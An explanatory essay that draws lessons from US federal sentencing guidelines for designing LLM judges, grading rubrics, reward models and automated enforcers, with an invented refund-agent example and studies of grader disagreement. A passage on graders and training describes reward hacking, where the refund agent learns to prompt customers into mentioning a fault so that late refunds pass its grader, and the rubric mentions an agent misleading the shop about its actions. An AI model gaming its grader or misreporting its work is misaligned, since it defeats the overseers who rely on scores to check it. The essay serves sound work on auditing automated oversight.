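# Limiting discretion in automated graders and enforcers: lessons from sentencing guidelines

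## Sentencing guidelines and automated graders: what each is and what they share

Sentencing guidelines are published rules that turn facts about a crime and an offender into a recommended range of punishment. US federal courts have used them since 1987. Congress wanted them to limit judges' discretion, meaning a decision-maker's freedom to choose among outcomes the rules allow.

AI developers now use language models to grade the work and conduct of other AI systems, and they write criteria so that these graders will treat like cases alike. Designers and auditors must decide how detailed the criteria should be, how strictly the graders should have to follow them, and who checks the results. Congress, the courts and a sentencing commission have argued over the same choices about sentencing for four decades and left a long record.

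### Sentencing before the guidelines

For much of American history, federal criminal statutes set a maximum punishment and left the choice of sentence to the judge. Judges imposed "indeterminate" sentences within wide statutory ranges, and a parole commission later decided when to release each prisoner, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025), a staff introduction to the system. Judges could consider almost anything in the defendant's life. The Supreme Court endorsed this practice in 1949, reasoning that punishment should fit the offender as well as the crime.

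In the early 1970s, Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, attacked judges' wide discretion in sentencing as "a regime of unreasoned, unconsidered caprice". *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law* (Covey, 2016) describes his objections. Judges choosing a sentence within a wide range had no rules for weighing a guilty plea, suspected perjury or regular churchgoing, and they responded to such facts in contradictory ways. They had little training in sentencing. Nobody required them to explain their decisions, so others had little to check or learn from. Frankel concluded that large numbers of similar people were receiving very different sentences for similar crimes. This is usually called unwarranted disparity, a difference in outcome between cases that are alike in every way that should matter.

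### The Sentencing Reform Act and the grid

Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The act abolished parole, so that prisoners would serve close to the sentence the judge announced, and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write the guidelines. The Commission sits in the judicial branch and has up to seven voting members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than four may belong to the same party, and at least three must be federal judges.

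Congress also required the guidelines to cover the variations that commonly arise in criminal cases and to prohibit or limit the use of several personal characteristics. It limited the width of each sentencing range, so the top may exceed the bottom by no more than 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater.

The Act's stated aim was to avoid unwarranted disparity while keeping enough flexibility for individual sentences. Covey treats this as a demand for both uniformity and proportionality, and argues that no set of rules can deliver both because any gain in one reduces the other. Even if that is too strict, the Commission had to decide which differences between cases should count when it chose which factors to list and which to leave out.

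The result is a grid. Offence levels run down the side from 1 to 43, and six categories of criminal history run across the top. Each cell holds a range in months, apart from the most severe, which reach life imprisonment. Here is a small piece of it, from a short overview by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025):

| Offence level | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
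| 24 | 51–63 | 57–71 | 63–78 | 100–125 |
| 26 | 63–78 | 70–87 | 78–97 | 120–150 |
| 27 | 70–87 | 78–97 | 87–108 | 130–162 |

### One robbery through the grid

The staff introduction works through a hypothetical bank robbery. The defendant recruited a minor to drive the getaway car, brandished a toy gun, and took $25,000, which was later returned to the bank. He pleaded guilty to one count of bank robbery, for which the statute allows anything from no prison time to 20 years.

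| Fact | Levels | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery (base offence level) | 20 | 20 |
| The money came from a financial institution | +2 | 22 |
| He brandished a "dangerous weapon" | +3 | 25 |
| The loss was more than $20,000 and less than $95,000 | +1 | 26 |
| He recruited and directed an accomplice | +2 | 28 |
| He used a minor to commit the crime | +2 | 30 |
| He accepted responsibility | −3 | 27 |

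The guidelines count criminal history points separately. The defendant gets none for an old assault conviction because it falls outside the time limits. He gets one point for a drug conviction that carried a short sentence, and two more because he was still on probation for it when he robbed the bank. These three points put him in Category II.

In the sentencing grid, offense level 27 and criminal history Category II give a range of 78–97 months. The 25 percent rule limits the top of the range to 25 percent above the bottom, which here is 97.5 months. The judge can therefore choose within a span of 19 months, compared with 240 under the statute.

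Judges still have considerable discretion, though, because the U.S. Sentencing Commission fixed how much each fact changes the offense level but left judges to find the facts. The toy gun counts as a dangerous weapon because the Manual's commentary covers objects that closely resemble one. The charge did not include a weapon, but the judge only has to find it more likely than not that the defendant brandished the toy. Without that finding, the total is 24 and the range is 57–71 months. In fraud cases, where the level rises with the amount lost, a judge need only make "a reasonable estimate of the loss" under the Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025).

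The punishment assigned to a given loss can change. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, raise the dollar thresholds to allow for inflation. The first increase for loss in a robbery now applies only to losses above $25,000, so a robber who took exactly $25,000 drops to level 26 and a range of 70–87 months.

The guidelines bound judges until 2005. In *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the system violated the Constitution because judges, rather than juries, were finding facts that raised a binding range. The Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges must still calculate and consider the range but may sentence outside it. Judge Tymkovich (2026), in *United States of America v. Malachi Mathias Moon Seals*, describes such a case. A man who had threatened members of Congress faced a range of 33–41 months,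 and the trial judge gave him five years' probation at the request of both sides and the probation office. Lawyers have distinguished "departures", which the Manual used to authorise, from "variances", which are based on a wider list of factors in the statute. Here, "departure" means any sentence outside the range.

### Language models as graders

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares outputs or records of behaviour. Developers use one when no exact check exists. A program can test whether code runs, but deciding whether an answer was helpful or a complaint was handled fairly requires judgment. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls LLM judges the default way to evaluate generated text at scale.

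The judge usually works from a rubric, which is the set of written criteria, with any weights and scales, that a grader is told to apply. A criterion may require a yes or no, a rating on an ordered scale, or a choice among unordered categories. A holistic rubric produces one overall score, while an analytic rubric scores each part of the question separately. Autorubric, an open-source framework built by Rao and Callison-Burch, uses analytic rubrics by default. It sends the model each criterion in a separate request so that a good impression on one does not affect the verdict on the next.

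The graders' scoring rule resembles the guidelines calculation in the robbery example. The grader adds up the weights of the criteria that the work meets, subtracts any penalties, and divides by the total of the positive weights. The framework then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose three criteria carry weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a false statement carries a penalty of 2. An answer that meets the criteria worth 3 and 1 but contains a false statement scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. The guidelines openly leave some choice within a range, but this calculation produces a single number, so any discretion the grader had is hidden in its verdicts on the separate criteria.

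A rubric still leaves an automated grader plenty of discretion, though more on some questions than on others. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models apply the same 931 yes-or-no criteria to the output of three AI research systems. The models agreed 78.5 percent of the time. They disagreed on about 28 percent of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 percent of those about listing items or depth of coverage. Sentencing guidelines similarly leave less room for dispute over a prior conviction than over an estimate of loss.

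A reward model produces the scores used to train another model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained attempts a task many times, the reward model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Some reward models learn from human preferences and return only a number, without any written criteria. An LLM judge with a rubric can also serve as a reward model.

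An automated enforcer is a system that applies a written policy to conduct and triggers a consequence, such as a block, a flag or a suspension. It may have an LLM judge inside it. What sets it apart is that something happens as soon as it decides, whereas a score in an evaluation can wait until a person looks at it. The whole chain, from the selection of conduct for review through grading to consequence and appeal, is the oversight pipeline. (One word needs care. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model under training a "policy"; "trained model" avoids confusion with the written policy that an enforcer applies.)

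### An invented example: the refund agent

A hypothetical online shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests by chat. Under the shop's written policy, a customer with a receipt can get a refund within 30 days of delivery. The time limit does not apply to faulty goods. A human must approve any refund above $100.

An LLM judge reads transcripts of the agent's conversations and scores how seriously the agent broke the policy:

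| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No breach |
| 1 | A slip in procedure that did not affect the refund decision |
| 2 | A wrong refund or refusal of $100 or less |
| 3 | A wrong refund or refusal above $100, or a refund above $100 without approval |
| 4 | The agent misled the customer or the shop about what it had done |

A customer with a receipt asks for $90 back on headphones that arrived 41 days ago, adding that they "never really worked", and the agent refunds the money. If the remark reports a fault, the refund was proper and the score is 0. If it is only grumbling, the agent paid $90 outside the time limit and the score is 2. The rubric sets the score for a late refund, but the judge has to decide whether this refund counts as one, just as the sentencing judge had to decide about the toy gun.

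LLM judges have some trouble with ordered scales like this one. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini-3-Flash's scores with reference labels on four ordered criteria for 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Depending on the criterion, the model matched the label exactly in 38 to 58 percent of cases and came within one step in 85 to 93 percent. An error of one step may hardly show in a monthly average. It matters a great deal if the shop automatically suspends the agent's power to pay refunds at a score of 3, which would make the judge part of an automated enforcer. If the developer instead trains the next version of the agent to earn low scores, the judge becomes a reward model.

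### Who does what

Both systems divide the work among several parties, and the parties roughly correspond.

| Federal sentencing | What this party does | Automated grading | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress and the Sentencing Commission | Set the limits of punishment and write the guidelines | Rubric author | Staff who write the refund policy and the 0–4 scale |
| Prosecutor | Chooses the charges and negotiates pleas | Case selector | The filter that picks transcripts for grading |
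| Fact-finder | Establishes what happened | Evidence supplier | The system that supplies the transcript, receipt and delivery date |
| Judge | Applies the guidelines and sets the sentence | LLM judge | The model that returns a score |
| Appeal court | Checks the calculation and the sentence | Reviewer | A person who rechecks disputed or sampled scores |
| Defendant | Bears the consequence | Graded model | The refund agent |

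The two systems differ most in how they establish facts. About 97 percent of federal defendants convicted of a felony or serious misdemeanour plead guilty, so in most cases no jury hears the evidence. A probation officer investigates and writes a report with a proposed guideline calculation. Both sides may object to it, and the judge must rule on any dispute that affects the sentence. In the refund example, the evidence supplier only passes on records, and the LLM judge decides all the facts from them. If the delivery date is missing from the file, the judge cannot recover it. Nobody objects on the agent's behalf unless the designer gives someone that task.

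Congress can also take a decision away from the judge altogether. A mandatory minimum is the lowest sentence a statute allows once a stated charge or fact is established. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that almost a quarter of federal cases in fiscal year 2024 carried one. The refund rubric would have an equivalent if its author required a score of at least 3 for any unapproved refund above $100, whatever the circumstances.

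Appeal courts need specific findings to review. Judge McHugh (2026), in *United States of America v. Megan Hess*, recounts how an appeal court faulted a two-level increase for vulnerable victims because the trial court had not made specific findings of vulnerability. The trial court heard new evidence, identified twenty-one vulnerable victims and imposed the same sentences of 240 months and 180 months, which the appeal court upheld in October 2026. The appeal left the sentences unchanged but produced findings that others could check. Autorubric likewise requires a reason with each verdict. But Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanations are rationalisations after the fact and no replacement for human review, so a plausible reason from the refund judge is weak evidence that the score rests on it.

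Within 30 days of a judgment, the court must send the Sentencing Commission the judgment, the judge's reasons, the probation officer's report, the charges and any plea agreement. A rubric author who kept only the scores would have much less information. To find out why scores differ, the author would also need the evidence the grader received and a record of how each transcript came to be graded.

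### Where graders differ from judges

Little published work directly connects sentencing guidelines with automated graders. Findings about courts describe people who work under rules, deal with lawyers, and have careers and reputations. These findings may not hold for a language model, so a designer has to test them on the grader in question.

That testing is easier than any available to researchers who study sentencing, because a grader can score the same case repeatedly. The shop can submit the headphones transcript fifty times and count the scores of 0 and 2. It can also change only the customer's name and compare the results. A real defendant normally gets one sentence from one judge. The closest equivalent is resentencing after an appeal, but there, as in the Hess case, the court knows its own earlier decision and may have new evidence.

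One model may also decide every case. Frankel complained about differences between judges, and a grading system with a single LLM judge has no such differences to measure. A serious error in that judge will still affect every transcript. On the synthetic conversations, Gemini-3-Flash scored too generously by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The disparity reappears when somebody changes the model, which is like replacing every judge in a court system at once. In the test with 931 criteria, OpenAI's research system scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini-3-Flash, on the same rubric.

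The difference that should worry a designer most is how quickly a model can adapt to its grader. Defendants adapt to courts more slowly, largely through lawyers who learn over many cases what earns a lower sentence. A model in training may receive thousands of scores from the same grader in a single run, and each can push it towards whatever the grader scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If the refund judge accepts any mention of a fault, the agent can learn to ask every late customer whether the item "ever really worked", and to pay the refund whatever the answer.

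## Measuring how much the outcome depends on the grader

Before limiting a grader's discretion, a designer needs to know where the rules allow it and how much it affects the scores. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether new rules helped. AI alignment researchers have measured how often written principles leave a choice open, and sentencing researchers have measured how much a sentence changes when a different judge takes the case.

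### Where the principles leave a choice

Much of the training data for language models comes from annotators, who see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better or safer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares these annotators, whether people or models, with judges. Both apply broad principles to unforeseen cases and have to weigh principles that conflict. But judges make a limited number of weighty decisions, while annotators make countless small ones that usually go unnoticed. Legal precedent also builds up slowly, which leaves time to correct mistakes, whereas a model can repeat an annotator's choice across millions of conversations as soon as it is released.

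For each principle, an "oracle", assumed to be perfect, decides which of the two answers fits that principle better, or that neither does. There is consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either. Under consensus, the annotator can legitimately choose only the favoured answer. Under conflict, the annotator has to choose between principles, and under indifference, no listed principle can explain the annotator's choice.

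Let Pref(a) be 1 if annotator a picks the second answer, −1 for the first and 0 for neither, and let Pref(c) record in the same way which answer fits principle c better. The product of the two is 1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Buyl and colleagues define four metrics:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Discretion arbitrariness | The probability that Pref(a) × Pref(c) = −1 for some principle c, given consensus and Pref(a) ≠ 0 |
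| Principle supremacy of c over d | The probability that Pref(a) × Pref(c) = 1, given Pref(c) × Pref(d) = −1 and Pref(a) ≠ 0 |
| Principle priority | Weights w, one per principle, chosen so that 1 / (1 + e^−(w(c) − w(d))) best predicts the supremacy of c over d, with frequent conflicts counting for more |
| Discretion discrepancy | The distance between two annotators' rankings of the principles, from 0 (same order) to 1 (reversed) |

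Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different answers in 100 pairs, and an annotator chooses the less harmful answer in 80 of them. The supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is then 0.8. The priority weights combine many such comparisons into one ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games.

The team applied the metrics to two public datasets of human preferences about safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. It used 21 principles, with GPT-4o as the oracle. Principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 percent of pairs. The table gives results for the human labels and for several models, all from 2024 or earlier.

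| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH / PKU (%) | Discrepancy from human ranking, HH / PKU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.9 / 14.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3 reward model trained on the human labels | 21.8 / 13.6 | 14.3 / 15.9 |
| Llama-3 chat model before training against that reward model | 66.1 / 48.2 | 69.0 / 51.3 |
| The same chat model afterwards | 67.3 / 50.3 | 71.2 / 51.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 / 6.9 | 36.6 / 22.2 |
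| GPT-4o | 0.7 / 0.9 | 35.1 / 25.1 |

On HH-RLHF, human annotators went against a consensus of the principles more than a quarter of the time. Calling this "arbitrary" may be too harsh, because the figure assumes that GPT-4o read each principle correctly and that the 21 principles cover everything an annotator ought to consider. GPT-4o itself went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, but this is a reason for caution about relying on its readings, because the same model supplied both the consensus and the choices. A designer who lets a judge model decide what the rubric requires, and then checks the judge against that decision, will likewise get a result that makes the judge look better than it is.

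The two Llama chat rows matter to anyone who uses a grader for training. The reward model learned a ranking close to the human one, but the chat model trained against it ended as far from the human ranking as it began. Measuring a reward model's discretion is therefore not enough to know the discretion of the model trained against it.

The online shop can sort its refund transcripts the same way. A person checks each clause of the refund policy separately and notes whether it makes the agent's decision a breach, makes it proper or has no bearing on it. Suppose the clauses settle 150 of 200 transcripts. A wrong score on one of those is simply an error. The grader has discretion over the other 50, which include the headphones transcript with its doubtful report of a fault.

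This sorting identifies the open questions, but not how differently two graders would answer them. Research on sentencing judges can measure that difference. The study of preference data can't, because it treats everyone who labelled a dataset as a single annotator.

### Why random assignment isolates the judge

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) defines disparity as the variation that would result if the same offender went through the system with every possible set of decision-makers. This definition excludes the question of whether the law draws the right distinctions, such as the one between crack and powder cocaine. Researchers can't put the same offender through the system repeatedly, so they have tried three substitutes.

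One way to measure how much a sentence depends on the judge is to send several judges the same written case. In a 1974 study, fifty federal judges in and around New York read identical reports. In one case, the most severe judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose 3 years. But the judges answered by post, without seeing a defendant or hearing lawyers argue. Later analysts attributed some of the spread to different guesses about when the parole authorities would release the offender.

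Another method is to compare similar real cases, which requires someone to decide what counts as similar. When the Sentencing Commission evaluated its guidelines in 1991, it grouped cases by the factors in the guidelines. Anderson and colleagues object that this only confirmed that judges were now following the guidelines. A government audit had the same weakness, since it found less variation in 57 of 58 groups of cases but had formed the groups from guideline scores. *The Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) calls this result unsurprising, because earlier judges had not weighed the facts exactly as the guidelines later did. A rubric author makes the same mistake by grouping transcripts by the new rubric's scores and then treating consistent scores within each group as a success.

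The third approach relies on the fact that many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Clerks have drawn judges' names from shuffled cards or from envelopes in a drum, and many courts later switched to software. Over enough cases, random assignment gives each judge in a courthouse about the same mix of crimes and offenders, including features that nobody recorded, so the caseload cannot explain why one judge's average sentence stays higher. The difference may still partly reflect how other people react to the judge. For example, prosecutors may charge differently once they know who will preside.

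Anderson and colleagues checked that cases were assigned to judges at random by interviewing court clerks and testing whether drug, fraud, violent and other cases were evenly spread among the judges. They kept 26 court offices and 77,201 cases from 1981 to 1993. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero because the random assignment covered all cases, not just those that ended in conviction.

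For two judges, their measure is the difference between the average sentences divided by the overall average. For more judges, it is the average difference over all possible pairs, again divided by the overall average. (Half of this figure is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality.)

Chance greatly inflates the measured gap between judges' average sentences. Sentences range from nothing to decades, so two identical judges with a few dozen cases each will have different averages. In the raw data for 1986–87, two judges in the same office differed by about 31 percent on average. When the researchers simulated identical judges by randomly reassigning each office's sentences, the gap was still about 24 percent. They therefore estimated the spread of the judges' true averages with a statistical model that treats extreme averages as partly luck, which gave a gap of 17 percent.

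### Before and after the guidelines

That 17 percent, or 4.9 months, is the expected difference between two typical judges in the two years before the guidelines took effect. In 1988–93 it was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank by roughly a third as a share of the average sentence but only by a fifth in months, because the average sentence rose from 29 to 35 months. Anderson and colleagues also compared the same judges before and after the guidelines and found that the gap fell from 17–18 percent to 8–13 percent.

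The researchers hesitate to credit the guidelines alone. Congress had set mandatory minimums for drug crimes in 1986, and they suspect that these contributed substantially. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the guidelines. The study also measures the sentences judges announced, but before the guidelines, parole authorities had their own grid and may already have evened out much of the difference in time served.

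Hofer and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Sentencing Commission, used the same lottery and called the guidelines' success "modest but meaningful". Some types of case showed no improvement, and some regional differences grew, particularly in drug trafficking. The judge accounted for 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent in 1994–95, according to their main figures as cited in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013).

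Those small percentages are compatible with a gap of 17 percent because most variation in sentences comes from the cases. A bank robber and a petty forger get very different terms from any judge. The judge's share of the total variation can therefore be small even when the choice of judge changes a particular defendant's sentence by five months. An auditor who reports only that "the judge model explains 2 percent of the variance" may hide a difference that matters to the people it affects.

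Comparing judges' average sentences also misses some of their disagreement. If one judge is harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs, and another is the reverse, their averages may be equal even though they disagree about nearly every case. Hofer and colleagues therefore call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg" of the disparity that appears when different judges sentence identical cases.

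### Did the gap grow again after *Booker*?

The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *Booker*. In 2007 it loosened them further in *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, which limited appeal courts' review and let judges depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the Commission's policy. Ryan Scott studied ten judges in the Boston courthouse. According to Yang's account of his results, the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, lenient and harsh judges came to differ by more than two years on average. Some judges continued to sentence below the guideline range in about 16 percent of cases, while others came to do so in as many as 53 percent.

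Yang's working paper covered the whole country, with over 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009. Before *Booker*, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, it added 5.3 months. The published version, Yang (2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also finds that the disparities doubled. These figures can be compared with the earlier ones by assuming that judges' severity follows a bell curve. Two judges picked at random then differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, which is roughly 2.9 months before *Booker* and 6.0 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

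The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared each judge's average percentage distance from the bottom of the guideline range with the average for all judges in the same city. The Commission concluded that in most cities a sentence increasingly depended on the judge. Nora Demleitner, a law professor, told Law360 that this conclusion was "melodramatic" because the Commission focused on differences between judges and neglected how long the sentences were.

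In *Did Booker Increase Disparity?*, Starr (2024) calls the evidence of a rise in disparity unpersuasive. In earlier work on racial disparity, she and Marit Rehavi objected that existing studies did not separate the effect of *Booker* from the events and trends around it.

That objection applies here too. *Booker* took effect in every federal court at once, so no courts were still bound by the guidelines and available for comparison. The judges also changed. Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than colleagues who had served when they were binding. That could be due to the ruling or to who was appointed. Comparing randomly assigned cases can show that judges in the same courthouse differ at a given time, but not why the difference grew.

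The differences between judges remain despite this objection, and Yang's national data are decent evidence that they widened. The gap also narrowed when the guidelines became binding and widened when they stopped being binding, which makes coincidence less likely. It is reasonable to believe that looser guidelines contributed to the doubling, but not that they caused all of it.

A rubric author can avoid this dispute by scoring the same transcripts under the old and new rubrics in the same week, with the same judge models. Any background trend then affects both sets of scores equally. This comparison was impossible for sentencing because nobody could sentence the same defendants under both binding and advisory guidelines.

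### Every judge scores every transcript

A test of graders needs no lottery. It can use a crossed design, in which every judge model scores every transcript several times. Differences in caseload disappear, and each score splits into parts:

score = overall average + transcript effect + judge's severity + disagreement about this transcript + run-to-run noise

Run-to-run noise is the spread among one judge's repeated scores for the same transcript. Severity is a judge's average score over all transcripts minus the average for all judges. A judge's disagreement about a particular transcript is its average score for that transcript, minus both the average score all judges gave it and the judge's severity.

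Suppose three judge models grade the refund agent, and their average scores over all transcripts are 1.2, 1.5 and 2.1. The pairs differ by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, an average of 0.6, which is 37.5 percent of the overall mean of 1.6. In the real test described earlier, two judge models gave OpenAI's research system 0.62 and 0.77, a difference of about 22 percent on the same measure.

These percentages need more careful interpretation than percentages of a prison term, where zero means no prison and every month is the same length. The refund scale also has a natural zero, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 0 to 1. If the shop numbered its five grades from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, the gap would still be 0.6 points, but the mean would be 2.6 and the percentage would fall to 23. An audit should also report the gap in points and how often changing the judge would move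 a transcript across the suspension threshold.

Judge A gives the headphones transcript 0 in all five runs, and judges B and C give it 2 in all five. The average is 1.33.

| Judge | Overall average | Severity | Expected score for headphones | Actual score | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.93 | 0 | −0.93 |
| B | 1.5 | −0.1 | 1.23 | 2 | +0.77 |
| C | 2.1 | +0.5 | 1.83 | 2 | +0.17 |

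Judge C's score is about what its general severity predicts. Judge B is usually a little lenient but scores this transcript harshly, while Judge A is far more lenient here than usual. Each judge gives the same score on every run, so the disagreement is stable.

Averaging several runs reduces noise, and a constant correction to a judge's scores can at least roughly offset its severity. Neither helps when judges consistently disagree about one transcript. Somebody has to read that transcript to find out what the judges understood differently. With only one run per judge, the auditor cannot tell this kind of disagreement from noise. Even with five runs, a fifth of the noise variance remains in each judge's average for a transcript, and the auditor should subtract it before reporting the variance due to disagreement.

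Chance can exaggerate the differences in severity between judges, as it did in court. If each judge scored a different set of 30 transcripts and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, two identical judges would differ by about 0.25 points on average. Giving every judge the same transcripts removes most of that error. To check whether the remaining error could explain a gap of 0.6, the auditor can shuffle the judges' names within each transcript a few thousand times and count how often a gap at least that large appears.

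### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often condense such a table of scores into one number, Krippendorff's alpha. It works with any number of raters, with missing scores, and with categories as well as numbers. The definition is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores for the same case. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table, whichever cases they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that scores for the same case are no closer than scores picked at random, and a negative value means that they are further apart.

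Suppose two judges give four transcripts the scores (0, 0), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (0, 2). The squared differences are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the observed disagreement, which is their average, is 1. The eight scores form 28 pairs, with an average squared difference of 3.43. Alpha is 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71.

If the scores are instead (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2), the judges again agree on three transcripts out of four and differ by 2 on the last. Expected disagreement is now 1, and alpha is 0. Because the transcripts hardly vary, the scores give no evidence that the judges can tell a good one from a bad one. So a shop whose agent seldom breaks the policy could get a low alpha even with decent judges. It should add transcripts with serious breaches to the test set and publish the plain agreement rate beside alpha.

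### When the disagreement lies in the rubric

A designer who finds a low alpha has reason to look at the cases before replacing the rater who stands out. One example comes from Thailand's bar examination. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. Every rater had the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation.

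Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for a group of three leading models, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Taken alone, these numbers suggest that the models were much the better graders. Question by question, the picture is different:

| Answers | Alpha, examiners | Alpha, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (5 answers) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
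| Question 3 (5 answers) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| All except three disputed answers to question 2 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The three disputed answers reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but did not cite the section of the code that decides the point. The regulation gives 0–1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but it does not specify where an answer with a missing citation falls on this scale. Examiner A gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8. The three models gave 5.5 to 7, and their explanations named the missing section every time. The examiners had also noticed the omission, and the dispute was about how many points to deduct for it.

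In the terms of the crossed design, most of the trouble was disagreement about particular cases, which all involved the same unanswered question. Someone who only compared panels with and without examiner A would have concluded that A was the problem, because every panel of three that included A had an alpha of 0.49 or less and every panel without A reached at least 0.63. But A agreed well with the other examiners on the other answers.

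Testing only the models would not have exposed that question. On the disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the range of B and C, three fell between the two readings, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.33. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that developers who choose a judge for its agreement with a human panel will tend to select the majority's reading, which may or may not be correct. A team that tested only language models could see a high alpha and conclude that its rubric was clear. The test should include a few human graders with different backgrounds, and their scores should stay separate until someone has examined where they disagree.

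The study is small. The 95 percent interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and the main finding rests on three answers and one dissenting examiner. The study also doesn't show whether examiner A was following a defensible reading of the regulation or a personal habit of punishing missing citations. A follow-up could test this by adding a sentence to the rubric that says how many points to deduct for a missing citation, then having the same examiners grade the answers again. If A's scores then match the others, the disagreement came from a gap in the rubric. The shop can run the same test on its headphones transcript by stating whether "never really worked" counts as reporting a fault, rerunning all three judges, and checking whether judge A still gives 0 while B and C give 2.

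## Writing criteria that produce correct decisions as well as consistent ones

Adding a sentence to the rubric on whether "never really worked" counts as reporting a fault could lead all three refund judges to give the headphones case the same score. If that sentence is wrong, all three scores will be too. A change in wording can therefore make a grading system more consistent without making it more correct. Legal scholars have long debated this problem as a choice between rules and standards.

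### Rules and standards

A rule attaches a fixed consequence to a few stated facts, while a standard names a goal or value and leaves the decision-maker to judge whether a case meets it. Covey contrasts a $50 fine for driving above 55 miles an hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions. Both aim to prevent unsafe driving, but an officer who enforces the speed limit doesn't have to judge whether the driving was unsafe, so the rule is quick to apply and easy to check.

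The facts stated in a rule only approximate its purpose, so every rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should. Covey gives the example of a town that bans vehicles from a park solely to protect picnickers from noise. The ban might block a silent statue of a car and allow a giant drum on wheels.

Under a standard, a careful decision-maker can admit the statue and keep out the drum. But careful people weigh circumstances differently, and when two of them disagree, a supervisor will struggle to show that either misapplied "reasonable". Standards therefore produce more inconsistency than rules, but rules take more work to write because the author has to foresee the cases. An automated grader may apply one criterion thousands of times a week, so careful drafting adds little work per case.

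An audit that compares judges' decisions catches only errors that make the judges disagree. Judges who apply a standard tend to make different mistakes, which show up as disagreement. But if a rule is wrong, all the judges who apply it faithfully make the same mistake, and the audit misses it.

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about an apartment where shoes are banned to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and people's verdicts on such cases depend on both. Repeated answers from one language model varied less than answers from a comparable group of people. So if an auditor runs a judge model fifty times and gets the same verdict each time, that is little evidence that people would all read the criterion that way.

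### Did the guidelines treat unlike offenders alike?

Critics of the federal guidelines thought the Commission had made sentences consistent but wrong in the same ways. Stephen Schulhofer, a law professor quoted by Covey, wrote in 1992 that the problem was "not disparity but excessive uniformity". Alschuler (2005) points out in *Disparity* that even a court that drew sentences by lot would treat everyone with the same number alike. Most people would still call the result unequal, because the number has nothing to do with what anyone deserves.

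Some of the guidelines' own measures were not much better. They once based an LSD dealer's sentence on the combined weight of the drug and its carrier, and a sugar cube weighs far more than a square of blotter paper. For the same amount of LSD, a dealer who used sugar cubes could face a sentence three times as long as one who used blotter paper, and nineteen times as long as one who sold the drug pure. The Supreme Court upheld this method in 1991. The Commission later switched to counting doses, but the mandatory minimums still depended on the carrier's weight when Alschuler wrote.

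Factors that are sensible individually can also combine badly. The guidelines raise the offence level for using a weapon and again for abducting a victim. Most abductors use weapons, and Alschuler notes that the two increases together far exceed the one for inflicting a life-threatening injury. He doubts that any commission can foresee how all its factors will overlap. A rubric author who assigns penalty points one criterion at a time runs the same risk.

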